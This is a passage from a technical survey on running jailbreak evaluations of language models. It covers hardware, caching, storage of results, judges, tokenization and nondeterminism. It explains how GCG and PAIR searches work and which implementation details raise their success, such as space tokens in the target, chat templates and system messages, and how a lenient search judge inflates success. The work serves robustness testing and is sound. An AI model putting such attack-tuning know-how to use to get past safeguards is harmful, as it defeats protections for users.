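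### Sharing a GPU between attacker, target and judge

At the usual 16-bit precision, a model's weights take up 2 GB per billion parameters. An attacker, a target and a judge, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, together need about 45 GB. That leaves hardly any room for the text the models are processing on a 48 GB chip, the type that Ehghaghi and colleagues used. GCG needs only one model during the search but keeps much more intermediate data. The 2023 paper on PAIR reports that GCG uses 72 GB of memory, which almost fills an 80 GB A100.

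vLLM is one of the most common inference servers, which are programs built to generate text quickly for many users. It reserves most of a GPU's memory when it starts, so a second model on the same GPU may fail to load unless the team lowers the share vLLM reserves.

Running the judge later solves the problem only for the final responses, because an attack like PAIR needs verdicts during the search. The models then have to run one at a time, on separate GPUs or elsewhere. In the system by Chen and colleagues, a settings file sets which attacker model to use and whether it runs locally or through an API (a provider's online interface), so a team can move that model off the GPU without changing the code. When every model ran through an API, PAIR needed 366 MB of ordinary memory and no GPU.

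Gradient attacks have a more basic incompatibility with fast servers. GCG uses a backward pass to estimate how replacing each token of the prompt would change the probability of the target response. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang run only the forward pass and return text, sometimes with token probabilities. Gradient attacks therefore usually run on a general library such as Hugging Face Transformers, which *AdversariaLLM* uses for its models. Fang and colleagues leave these attacks out because their system has no interface for gradients.

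Using the general library for everything would be simpler but slower. Generating the example's 120,000 responses one at a time, at 10 seconds each, takes 333 hours. A server that generates 50 at once, at the same speed per response, takes less than 7 hours. A grid that includes GCG therefore often runs the same target in two programs, and an attack transferred from one to the other may weaken if they format the prompt differently.

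### Clusters and configuration files

Most university clusters schedule their GPUs with Slurm, a program that keeps a queue of jobs and starts each one when the hardware it needs is free. Its most useful feature for a grid is the job array, which submits one script as many numbered copies. Each copy uses its number to look up its settings. *Running on a GPU Cluster*, eval-learn's guide to a different kind of benchmark, assigns one technique to each copy.

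The single-job example in that guide requests one GPU for four hours. If loading the model takes five minutes and each GCG prompt takes 20, a job can finish 11 prompts within that limit, so the example's 800 prompts need an array of 73 jobs. *AdversariaLLM* submits its jobs to Slurm through the Python library submitit. HarmBench can also use Slurm, or it can stay on one machine and either run everything in sequence or spread jobs over the GPUs with Ray, a library for parallel computing. Its developers recommend Slurm for generating prompts on several machines at once.

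Most recent systems describe the grid in configuration files. In PandaGuard, the software behind PandaBench, a file names the attacker, defender, target and judges along with their settings, and researchers change the experiment by editing the file. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a platform called Hawk that runs every combination of the tasks, agents and models listed in a single file, according to METR's *Running Evaluations*. Fang and colleagues run each combination of model and dataset as a separate process, so a crash in one doesn't stop the others.

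Running every combination is convenient but can be wasteful for jailbreaks. If the attack runs inside each combination, a static attack makes the same 100 prompts 40 times, once for each pair of model and defense. The example then needs 40,000 prompt-making tasks again instead of 7,700. HarmBench avoids this by making prompts in a separate stage.

Hawk builds on Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Eval Sets* explains how Inspect groups runs into evaluation sets. Inspect's basic unit, also called a task, combines a dataset with a procedure for answering and scoring it. For the example grid, a team could define one task for each of the 50 pairs of attack and defense setting and run them all on the eight models. A companion package, Inspect Flow, generates such sweeps from lists of parameters.

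### Rate limits, retries and slow jobs

Extra GPUs don't help with closed models, because the provider limits how many requests a customer can send per minute. Suppose the limit is 500. The 15,000 final responses for one target model's 50 cells then take half an hour. If the defense-aware attack is PAIR with its full 60 queries per request, its searches on that model add 5 × 100 × 60 = 30,000 queries, which take another hour.

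Inspect runs at least ten tasks in parallel by default and spreads them across models, so that they don't all wait for the same provider. Hawk also adjusts the number of simultaneous requests, raising it until the provider starts to reject requests and then cutting back. The default ceiling is 500, according to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*.

When a request fails, the usual remedy is to wait and try again. Inspect restarts a failed task up to ten times, but by default it sets no limit on retries of a single request. METR warns that a run can then show the status "Running" while the provider rejects every request. A fixed maximum, which Zhang, Lei and colleagues let the user set, makes this problem visible.

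Retrying a request makes sense after a network fault, but not after a provider's safety filter blocks it. Chen and colleagues found that some attack prompts triggered the content moderation of closed models, which then produced no harmful answer. If a harness records these blocks as technical errors and drops them, it will overstate the ASR. For example, if 20 of 100 requests succeed and the filter blocks 15, the ASR is 20%, but dropping those 15 raises it to 24%.

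Another common delay comes from stragglers, a few jobs that run far longer than the rest and hold up the next stage. PAIR is prone to them because one search may end after the first query and another only after the sixtieth. Starting the longest jobs first helps, as does giving each GPU a new request whenever it is free instead of assigning it a fixed list. For responses that stall halfway, UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists a timeout that abandons the attempt after a period with no output and tries again.

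### Resuming after a crash

A grid that runs for days will probably be interrupted, and resuming it requires knowing which work is complete. The simplest method is to let the user choose a slice of the dataset, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues do, but then someone has to work out where the run stopped. Fang and colleagues provide an option to resume a run, and their batch runner updates its progress record in a single step, so a crash can't leave the record half written.

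In Inspect, the user repeats the original command. The software checks the log directory, skips the finished tasks and reuses completed requests from the unfinished ones. The user can also add models or repetitions to the command, so a team could begin with one response per request and sample two more later.

Reusing results depends on matching each one to the right request. Unless the dataset has its own identifiers, Inspect numbers the requests in order, and these numbers no longer match the same requests if the order changes between runs. Inspect detects shuffling done by its own function but not shuffling done any other way. Explicit identifiers prevent mismatches, which would be especially damaging for paired comparisons between cells because these assume that both verdicts belong to the same request.

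Running more requests at once is faster, but an interruption can then lose more work. UK AISI notes that running 100 requests at once on a dataset of 100 may leave very few completed ones to recover. Inspect can also save its state within a request, by default every 500,000 tokens, and Hawk can do so every ten minutes, but only for agents whose code supports it. Saving after each request is enough for most jailbreak attacks, because a crash then loses at most one search per GPU.

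Hawk can also cap spending on a whole evaluation set. When a run reaches the cap, Hawk cancels the unfinished work and keeps the completed results, and the user can raise the cap and continue. An ASR calculated from these partial results would be too high for PAIR, because its successful searches end sooner than its failed ones and so are overrepresented.

### Speedups that can change the results

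Loading models once and reordering jobs should leave the ASR unchanged apart from chance. Other ways of saving time alter the experiment:

| Speedup | How it can change the ASR |
|---|---|
| Storing weights at lower precision | The target is slightly different |
| Processing more requests in one batch | Small numerical differences can alter responses |
| Fewer search steps or candidates | The attack is weaker |
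| Reusing prompts for other targets or defenses | A target-specific or defense-aware attack becomes static |
| Time limits | The slowest requests count as failures or go missing |
| Reusing cached responses | Repeated samples are copies of one another |
| Stopping at the first success | The result depends on the judge used in the search |

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B and got an ASR of 77% with 16-bit weights and 71% with 8-bit weights. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a cell of 100 requests, but it is large enough that teams should report the precision they used.

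Problems with caching are easier to overlook. Many harnesses save each response and return it when the same prompt is sent again, which saves money when a run restarts. But if the cache identifies responses by prompt alone, the second and third samples for a request will be identical to the first. The example grid would then appear to have 300 responses per cell when it really has 100. Including the sample number in the cache key prevents this.

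Stopping at the first success saves the most queries on weak targets, where many searches end within a few queries. However, a lenient judge may end a search by accepting a response that a stricter judge would reject. If the team later switches to the stricter judge, that request counts as a failure, even though a longer search might have succeeded.

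## How results are stored and why judging is run separately

A team that may later switch to a stricter judge needs to store each response along with its verdict and the prompt and settings that produced the response. Otherwise, it would have to rerun the grid to answer new questions about it.

### Three linked tables

A simple layout has one table for attack prompts, one for responses and one for verdicts. Each response row contains the ID of its prompt, and each verdict row contains the ID of its response. One chain of rows might look like this, with harmless placeholder text:

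| Table | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Prompt ID | P-0412 |
| | Request ID | R-07 |
| | Attack | Template 3, version 2 |
| | Made for | Any target model |
| | Text | "Write a story in which a baker explains how to bake bread." |
| Responses | Response ID | S-9130 |
| | Prompt ID | P-0412 |
| | Run ID | 5e1c |
| | Model and defense | Model A, input filter |
| | Sample number | 2 |
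| | Status | Complete |
| | Text | "The baker heated the oven to 220 °C." |
| Verdicts | Verdict ID | V-2007 |
| | Response ID | S-9130 |
| | Judge | Judge B, prompt version 1 |
| | Status | Complete |
| | Score | 0.04 |
| | Label | Not harmful |

With the mix of attacks assumed earlier, the 400-cell grid has 7,700 prompt rows, 120,000 response rows and 120,000 verdict rows per judge. The five static attacks account for 500 of the prompts but half of the responses. The "made for" field records whether the attack in a defended cell was adapted to the defense or reused from elsewhere, which can't be determined from a table of ASRs.

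A defense may rewrite the prompt before it reaches the target, so the harness should also save the text that the target received. For attacks on text, *AdversariaLLM* stores the ID of every token passed to the model at every step of the search, including tokens from the system prompt and the chat template (the formatting that marks where each message starts and ends). A researcher could then see, for example, that a template had inserted the current date.

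### What identifies a run

The run ID in the response table points to a saved copy of the settings. To repeat a run, another team needs the exact model revision, the code commit (the saved version of the code), the parameters of the attack and defense, the system prompt, the chat template and the decoding settings, such as temperature and output limit. It also needs the seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, the date, the hardware and the provider that served the model.

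Harnesses can record most of this automatically. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields that Inspect saves, including the model, its arguments and generation settings, the versions of installed packages and the code commit. Another field shows whether the code had uncommitted changes, in which case the commit doesn't fully describe what ran. If someone changes settings during a run, Inspect also logs the changes, who made them, when and why. The standard fields don't include the type of GPU, so a team has to add that itself.

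The evaluation date matters most for closed models. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's ASR on OpenAI's GPT models fell substantially after they released their attack prompts, probably because of safety patches. Their leaderboard therefore lists the evaluation date for each entry. It also lists whether the model ran locally or through a cloud provider, a difference that changed the ASR by up to 3 points for some open models.

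A complete record doesn't guarantee identical responses. *AdversariaLLM* warns that results can vary slightly between types of hardware even when every seed is the same.

### Keys, caches and append-only storage

A harness that resumes a run or reuses saved responses has to recognize when two calls to the model are the same. The usual method is to put everything that affects the response into one text and compute a hash of it, a short string that changes if any part of the text changes:

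key = hash(model revision, prompt, system prompt, chat template, defense, decoding settings, sample number)

The text has to follow a fixed format, or identical settings will produce different keys. For example, a temperature might be written as 0 in one place and 0.0 in another (*Response Cache*, in the documentation for lmms-eval, a harness for models that process images as well as text). The date belongs in the record but not in the key, because a key containing the date would not match on a later day.

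If a cache key omits something that affects the response, the cache can return outdated responses. An older cache in lmms-eval identifies each response within a model's folder only by task name and question number. If a team raised the output limit from 150 tokens to 512, that cache would keep returning the responses generated under the old limit. The newer cache also hashes the task's configuration and the generation settings, so it would call the model again.

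However, even the newer key identifies a question by its number, not by the text sent to the model. That works for an ordinary benchmark with one prompt per question, but a jailbreak grid sends many prompts for the same request, so the key has to include the attack prompt itself. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect's key includes the prompt, along with the model's name and web address, the generation settings and the repetition number.

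Model names can cause the same problem, because a name such as gpt-5.5 may refer to a newer version next month. Inspect would keep returning cached responses from the old version until they expire, after a week by default. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50% of requests to the old version and 20% to the new one. If 60 of the 100 responses in a cell come from the cache and 40 from the new version, the ASR will be about 38%, which is wrong for both versions. UK AISI recommends using a name with an explicit version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23.

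Append-only storage makes such mistakes easier to trace. The harness adds new rows but never changes old ones, so a rerun or a corrected verdict is stored alongside the result it replaces. lmms-eval writes each response to an append-only log before updating its lookup database. If the program crashes between the two steps, it rebuilds the missing database entries from the log.

Inspect keeps earlier results in most cases, though it isn't strictly append-only. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that retrying a failed run creates a new file. When a researcher corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the old value stays in the history, and the researcher can attach a name and a reason to the change.

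### Missing results are not refusals

A response can be missing because the request timed out, or empty because something failed. A provider may block the prompt, and a judge may return text that the harness can't parse into a verdict. If the harness records all of these as "not harmful", they look like refusals and lower the attack success rate (ASR). The harness therefore needs to store the status in a separate field from the verdict.

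Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and another 20 time out. The ASR is 40/100 = 40% if the timeouts count as failures and 40/80 = 50% if they are excluded. The choice of denominator alone creates a gap as large as the real difference that took about 385 requests per cell to detect with separate samples.

Neither figure is necessarily right. If all 20 timed-out requests would have succeeded, the ASR would be 60%, so it could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Leaving out the timeouts assumes that they resemble the other 80 requests, which is doubtful because refusals are usually short and a timeout is more likely to interrupt a long answer. The best solution is to rerun the 20 requests. If that isn't possible, the team should report the number of timeouts and both figures.

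The right treatment depends on what failed:

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The target refuses | Count as a failed attack |
| The provider blocks the prompt | Count as a failed attack on the service, but report separately |
| The request times out | Rerun, or report both denominators |
| The output is empty | Find out whether the model or the software caused it |
| The judge's verdict is unreadable | Rerun the judge on the same response |

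UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* similarly separates verdicts from errors and unscored responses. A scorer in Inspect can return any of the three, but only verdicts enter the average. In its example, one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable verdict give an accuracy of 50%, because only the first two count. Inspect can also save a reason code, which separates a refusal by the target from an empty output or a failure of the judge. The last category matters for jailbreaks because judges can refuse too, as Llama 3 8B often did in tests by Chao and colleagues.

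The count of unscored responses can still mislead. By default, Inspect averages the scores of the repeated responses to each request and ignores the unscored ones. If a request has one success and two unreadable verdicts, its average is 100% and the final count of unscored requests is zero. The individual scores still show the two missing verdicts.

Fang and colleagues leave failed calls out of the ASR, which would give 50% in the example. Compared with counting these calls as failures, leaving them out can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Yet they tell the AI agents that write the attack code that it prevents failed attacks from inflating the success rate.

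Provider blocks are harder to classify because they don't always look like errors. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes safety classifiers in Claude 5 models that can decline a request. The provider then returns a normal response with a special stop reason, and Inspect by default passes it on for scoring, where it typically gets zero. That score is correct for a test of the whole service, since the block is one of the service's defenses, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the classifiers.

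Users can also have another model answer after a block, for example Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5. If that answer is harmful, a careless analyst would count it as a success against Fable 5, even though Fable 5's classifiers stopped the attack. Inspect records both the model the user requested and the one that answered, and a jailbreak grid needs both fields.

### What four systems keep

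The systems differ in how much of an experiment another team could check from the files alone:

| System | Prompts and responses | Verdicts | Settings and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdversariaLLM* | Input tokens and sampled responses for every search step | Scores from each judge | Model, dataset and attack settings; time and FLOPs |
| JailbreakBench | One prompt and response per request | Yes or no | Attack or defense settings; queries and tokens |
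| Jailbreak Foundry | A trace for each request | Yes or no | Configuration and cost |
| Inspect | Full conversation and output | Scores from several judges, with reasons and edits | Generation settings, code commit, package versions and token use |

*AdversariaLLM* keeps the most detail about the search. By default it evaluates the attack at every step, whereas most tools test only the final prompt. Researchers can therefore see how many steps an attack needed and recalculate its ASR for a smaller budget. But with GCG's usual 500 steps, the 800 searches in the example grid would produce 400,000 responses, more than three times the grid's 120,000 final responses. The toolbox treats any defense as part of the model, so a team testing input filters has to add a field for them.

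JailbreakBench's published files let other researchers test the same prompts on a new model or defense without repeating the search that found them, but they contain too little information to check the search itself. Jailbreak Foundry, the system by Fang and colleagues, records how many tokens and queries each attack used, which is useful for comparing attacks' resource use. Inspect has the best record of the software and of later changes to the scores. Its format is the most practical starting point for a grid with several judges, if the attack code also logs its search.

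### Why judging comes afterwards

In the example grid, finding the attack prompts takes about 328 GPU hours, mostly for GCG. If the team has saved the 120,000 final responses, it can apply a new judge to all of them without repeating that work. The saved text takes up only about 250 MB, at 512 tokens per response and roughly four characters per token.

UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an option that makes Inspect generate responses without scoring them, and a separate command that scores the saved log later. By default, the command writes a new file and leaves the original unchanged. Researchers can run the command again with another judge and add its scores to the existing ones.

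Storing the target's responses lets researchers compare judges on identical text. Any disagreement then comes from the judges, and researchers can read the responses where the judges disagree. If two judges instead score separate runs of the same attack, their results differ partly because the target gave different responses. Scoring stored responses is also the easiest way to measure a judge's errors against human labels.

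Running the judge separately also means that it and the target model don't have to share hardware. JailbreakBench's judge is Llama 3 70B, and its weights take up about 140 GB at 16-bit precision, which is too much for a single 80 GB GPU even without a target model. A team can generate all the responses on small GPUs and then rent a larger machine for the judge.

Running the judge separately also prevents its faults from affecting the response. When a judge's provider fails during an ordinary Inspect run, the setting that retries errors can rerun the whole sample, including the target's generation. The judge then scores a new response, which gives the request an extra try. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can distort results in this way if certain inputs cause more errors than others. If judging is a separate stage, the harness can send the same response to the judge again.

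### What rescoring can't recover

Rescoring works fully only when the judge didn't influence which prompts and responses were generated. The judge does influence them in PAIR and in a variant of GCG in *AdversariaLLM* that uses judge feedback during optimization. A different judge might have led either attack to different prompts, and rescoring can't show what those would have been.

Early stopping also leaves gaps in the results. Suppose 70 of 100 searches end early because the judge used during the search accepts a response, and a stricter judge later confirms only 50 of the 70. If the stricter judge finds no successes among the 30 searches that ran to the end, the ASR at the full budget is between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of the 20 unconfirmed searches would have succeeded if they had continued.

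To narrow that range, the team has to resume those 20 searches, which is possible only if the harness saved their state. For PAIR, that state includes the attacker model's conversation so far. A simpler design runs every search to the end of its budget and saves every response, but it makes more queries than a design that stops early.

### Why the search judge and the final judge should differ

The search judge guides an attack or determines when it stops, and the final judge determines whether the result counts toward the ASR. Using the same model and prompt for both makes the ASR too high, because the search continues until the judge accepts a response, even if it does so by mistake.

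Suppose an attack never gets a truly harmful response to a certain request, but the judge has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it calls 5% of harmless responses harmful. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 60 tries is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The same judge would then almost always record a success. A second judge with the same error rate, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, would accept only 5% of those false successes, lowering the false success rate from 95% to about 5%. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The risk of a false success also grows with the number of tries, so it is highest for the attacks with the largest budgets.

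A shared judge can distort defended cells in the opposite direction. If an output guard uses the same classifier and threshold as the final judge, it withholds every response that the judge would count as harmful. The ASR is then zero, even if the classifier lets many harmful responses through.

For this reason, Chao and colleagues bar attacks and defenses submitted to JailbreakBench from using its final judge. They also reserve the right to read the submitted responses and flag entries with many false positives. Fang and colleagues tell their coding agents to put any scoring an attack needs in the attack's own file and not to use the harness's judges. This separates the code, but an attack could still call GPT-4o, the model behind their standard final judge. A stricter rule would require attacks to use a different model from the final judge's for scoring, preferably one from another developer.

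### JudgeZoo

Many papers use their own judge or change an existing one, which makes their ASRs hard to compare. JudgeZoo, a companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, collects 13 judges from earlier work behind a single interface. Researchers can use it without *AdversariaLLM* to judge responses from any harness.

Four of the judges are prompts for a general language model, including the one used with PAIR. Eight are models trained for the task, such as HarmBench's classifier and two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The last is a filter from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that removes false positives.

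A prompt-based judge is fully defined only by its prompt and the model it runs on together. Two papers that both report using "the PAIR judge" may have used different judges, because one sent the prompt to GPT-4 and the other to a smaller model. JudgeZoo warns users when their choice of model departs from the original setup, but later readers don't see that warning, so the verdict table should also record the judge's model, prompt and settings.

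Judges return different types of output, such as a probability of harm, a rating or a category. To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), researchers have to convert these outputs to yes or no, and they often choose their own thresholds. If one team counts probabilities above 0.5 as harmful and another counts those above 0.8, a response with a score of 0.7 is a successful attack for the first team and a failed one for the second. If the table keeps the original score, anyone can apply either threshold without running the judge again.

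### Restricting access to harmful text

A finished grid contains thousands of harmful answers and the prompts that produced them. Separate tables make it easier to limit who can read this text. Most analysis needs only IDs, statuses, scores and labels, so the whole team can work with the verdict table while only a few people can read the prompts and responses.

The verdict table is safe to share only if it contains no quotations. Inspect's built-in judges save their output as an explanation, which may repeat parts of the response. For publication, a team can export a list of Inspect's log headers, which contain the settings and overall scores but not the individual samples. The headers also need checking, because a setting can contain text.

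Restricting or deleting the response table isn't enough, because there are easily forgotten copies outside the main tables. Inspect's cache is normally in the user's own folder, and a temporary database of recent samples remains for three days after the run. The log also includes the raw requests and responses for the first few calls to each model and for all errors.

Chao and colleagues made JailbreakBench openly available after showing the prompts and results to leading AI companies. They argue that most of the information in the answers is already available through search engines. That argument was reasonable for 100 fairly general requests and the models of 2024, but it is weaker for detailed answers from much more capable models. Whether to publish the attack prompts is a separate question, since other researchers need them to reproduce the results.

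Retrying an Inspect run from another team's log can be unsafe because the retry executes code named in the log. UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust.

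## Controlled tests of implementation and serving details

Two teams can use the same attack, model and requests and still get different ASRs because their software formats, shortens or rounds something differently. To measure the effect of one such detail, researchers change it and hold everything else fixed.

### One attack in six setups

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B in six versions of one test. Each version used the first 100 requests in HarmBench and 250 search steps per request, and a request counted as a success if the prompt from any step worked. The reference setup used Meta's recommended chat template, a strict filter on the tokens GCG could use, and 16-bit (BF16) weights.

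| Change from the reference setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Default template from Hugging Face | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used version of GCG | 78% |
| Filter that also allows characters outside basic English text | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A researcher might choose any of these setups in good faith. Even with a system message, the ASR ranges from 71% to 85%.

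Some of the range from 71% to 85% is probably due to chance. An unpaired test of these two results gives a p-value of about 0.02, but they are the lowest and highest of five, and the difference is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten possible pairs. A paired test on the individual verdicts might be more sensitive. The drop to 47% without a system message is far too large to be due to chance.

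The paper also says that 8-bit weights lower the ASR by 14%. That figure comes from comparing the 8-bit setup with the Hugging Face setup, which also has a different template. Changing only the weights lowers the ASR by 6 points.

Models are trained with the chat template's markers in particular places, so a different template can change the response even when the user's words are the same. The number format determines how precisely the computer stores each weight, and an 8-bit format has only 256 possible values.

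The system message can raise or lower the ASR. Removing it made GCG much weaker against Llama 3.1, but removing the one Chao and colleagues use for Llama 2 would probably help an attacker, because it tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Chao and colleagues report an ASR of 3% for GCG against Llama 2 7B. Beyer and colleagues left out the system message, as the developer recommends, and got 91%. The two tests also differ in their requests, judges and response lengths, and in whether every step's prompt counts, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the system message.

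*AdversariaLLM* warns that a model trained to resist attacks under one system message may look robust but overly cautious with that message, and less robust and less cautious with another. A grid that gives every model the same system message may therefore put some defenses at a disadvantage.

### Token sequences that nobody can type

GCG works directly on tokens, but a chatbot user can send only text, which a tokenizer then splits into tokens by its own rules. Some token sequences that GCG finds therefore can't result from any text a user types.

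Suppose GCG chooses the token "foot" followed by the token "ball". If the tokenizer has a single token for "football", it will encode the typed text as that token instead, and the model will receive different tokens from the ones GCG tested.

Most implementations check for this by converting the attack's tokens to text and back, and rejecting the sequence if it changes. But they check the attack's part of the prompt alone. If the harmful request ends in "foot" and the attack's part begins with "ball", each passes separately, but the tokenizer merges them when they are joined. *AdversariaLLM* tokenizes the whole conversation at once, so it detects these merges.

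In a test of 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, the newer filter rejected 56.4% of candidates and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters were impossible to type.

The stricter filter barely changed the ASR in the six-setup test (77% against 78%). The filter still matters because an attack that works only on token sequences that text can't produce isn't a threat to a service that accepts text. Beyer and colleagues also found that widely used code sometimes lets through control tokens, which mark things such as the end of a turn and which a user normally can't insert. They recommend that attack code keep every candidate as text that a user could send.

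### A space before the first word

GCG searches for a prompt that maximizes the probability of a chosen opening to the model's response, such as "Sure, here is". Llama 2 almost always begins its response with a space token. If the target opening leaves out that token, the prompt has to stop the model from producing it, which is much harder than changing an ordinary word.

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 7B with and without the space token in the target. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the token and 63% without it. Software usually removes the space when it converts tokens to text, so a researcher who reads the responses would see nothing wrong. The only reliable check is to compare the target with a real response token by token.

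*AdversariaLLM* reports that its corrections, which include the space token and the tokens that end a turn, raise the ASR by up to 28%, and it illustrates this with GCG on the same model. The two papers share a lead author and the gap is the same size, so they aren't independent evidence that such large effects are common, but they show that one invisible token can matter more than most differences between published attacks.

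The wording of the target also matters. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request and measured the probability that each would begin its answer with "Sure, here's". This probability varied widely and was extremely low for several models with extra safety training, probably because their training data contained similar openings. A low ASR for GCG on such a model may reflect a poor choice of opening as well as a strong defense.

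### Batches of unequal prompts

A harness sends many prompts to the model together to save time. The prompts usually differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens that the model has to ignore. Ideally, each response is the same as if the harness had sent its prompt alone.

*AdversariaLLM* compared batched and single-prompt responses from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. Over 256 tokens, only 19% of the batched responses matched the single-prompt response with the standard Hugging Face function, compared with 71% with the toolbox's own function. The mismatches with the Hugging Face function were much larger than rounding would explain, which suggests that the software was mishandling prompts of unequal length.

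The exact percentages are hard to reconcile with the toolbox's other results. If 71% of responses matched for all 256 tokens, the average match would be at least 182 tokens long, but a table in the same paper gives an average of 53. Many responses may have ended early, or the figures may come from different tests.

That table also covers five other models. The most worrying result is for R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG. With the standard function, its batched responses matched for less than half a token on average, so most of them differed from the first token. With the new function, they matched for 110 tokens. The test did not measure ASR, but a grid that ran R2D2 through the standard function may not have tested the defense as its developers intended. For Phi-3 mini, however, the new function did slightly worse than the standard one.

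### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This uses no random numbers, so the same prompt should always get the same response. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the responses often differ anyway.

The problem starts with rounding, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. In a format with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The sum of the same three numbers therefore depends on the order in which they are added. BF16 has between two and three decimal digits of precision, so this example is fairly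 realistic.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each value, and a GPU divides this work among many small processors. When the batch is large, each processor can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, that would leave some processors idle, so the software may split each sum across several processors and add the partial results at the end. The batch size can therefore change the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result.

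Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in results to server load, since a request may share its batch with two others at one moment and fifty at the next. For these computations, it rejects the common explanation that the processors finish in an unpredictable order. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

These small differences change the response only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025), the model's next word was "know" in one run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run it was "have", by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two responses differed from then on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none on those near 0 or 1. A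 model's response should therefore be stable when it is nearly certain to refuse, but may not be when it is close to complying.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

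Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. Each token passes through only a few parts of the network, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that which experts process a token may depend on other requests in the batch, because each expert can handle only a limited number of tokens.

### How often the verdict changes

A change in a response's wording may not change the verdict. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on math and coding problems with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a math contest had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 setups. But the contest has only 30 problems, and reasoning models write very long responses, which gives small differences many chances to grow. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation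 was 0.9 points, less than half the standard error from sampling 500 problems if accuracy is near 50%.

Kadadekar (2026) provides the most direct evidence on refusals in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. The study ran the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Under automatic scoring, safety verdicts changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for ordinary test questions. Manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it relies on a single reviewer.

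A larger test with 15 models found no general tendency for safety verdicts to change more often than others. The rate of changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. Verdicts changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, whereas the changes in the original three models leaned toward unsafe answers.

In a cell of 100 requests, even the highest rate would change only two or three verdicts, and some of these changes would cancel out. The effect is well below the margin of error from the choice of requests. Verdicts may change more often in jailbreak grids, because an attack that stops at its first success tends to produce prompts that only just work. Nobody has yet measured this for search-based attacks such as GCG.

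### The price of identical output

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch, so the response doesn't depend on the batch either. Thinking Machines Lab got the same response to the Feynman question all 1,000 times with its own batch-invariant code. In Kadadekar's follow-up on 55 cases that had seemed sensitive to batching, 22 verdicts changed in the standard version of vLLM and none changed in its batch-invariant mode.

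With the original code, a job that took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement. Both vLLM and SGLang now have built-in modes for this, but these modes are still slow. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal per output token and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long, depending on the model and load.

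Newer methods add much less overhead. Many fast routines are batch-invariant by themselves, but outputs vary when the server chooses among them according to the batch. Detent fixes those choices in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time when tuned for the workload. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary routines but always gives them a batch of the same shape, which added 5.4% to 6.9% overhead in tests with batches of four. *Vosti* (2026), a separate engine, generates text up to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is still slower than vLLM's default modes.

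For the 400-cell grid, a server that needs just under 7 hours to generate the final responses would need between 11 and 69 hours with the built-in modes and about 8 with Detent. The GCG searches alone take 267 hours, so identical output for the final responses would be practical even with the slower modes.

Higher precision is another option. Yuan and colleagues found that over 90% of one model's responses to the 500 math problems diverged at some point under BF16, but only 2.2% did under FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

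Batch-invariant software gives identical output only on the same type of hardware with the same software version, so a second team with different GPUs may still get different responses. If a team uses it to sample three responses at temperature 0, all three will be the same. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs and error bars where resources permit, and FP32 for a single greedy run. This is sensible advice for measuring ASR too. Identical output is most useful for debugging, when a team wants to check whether a change in its code altered any responses. The same applies to a language-model judge.

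### The length of the response

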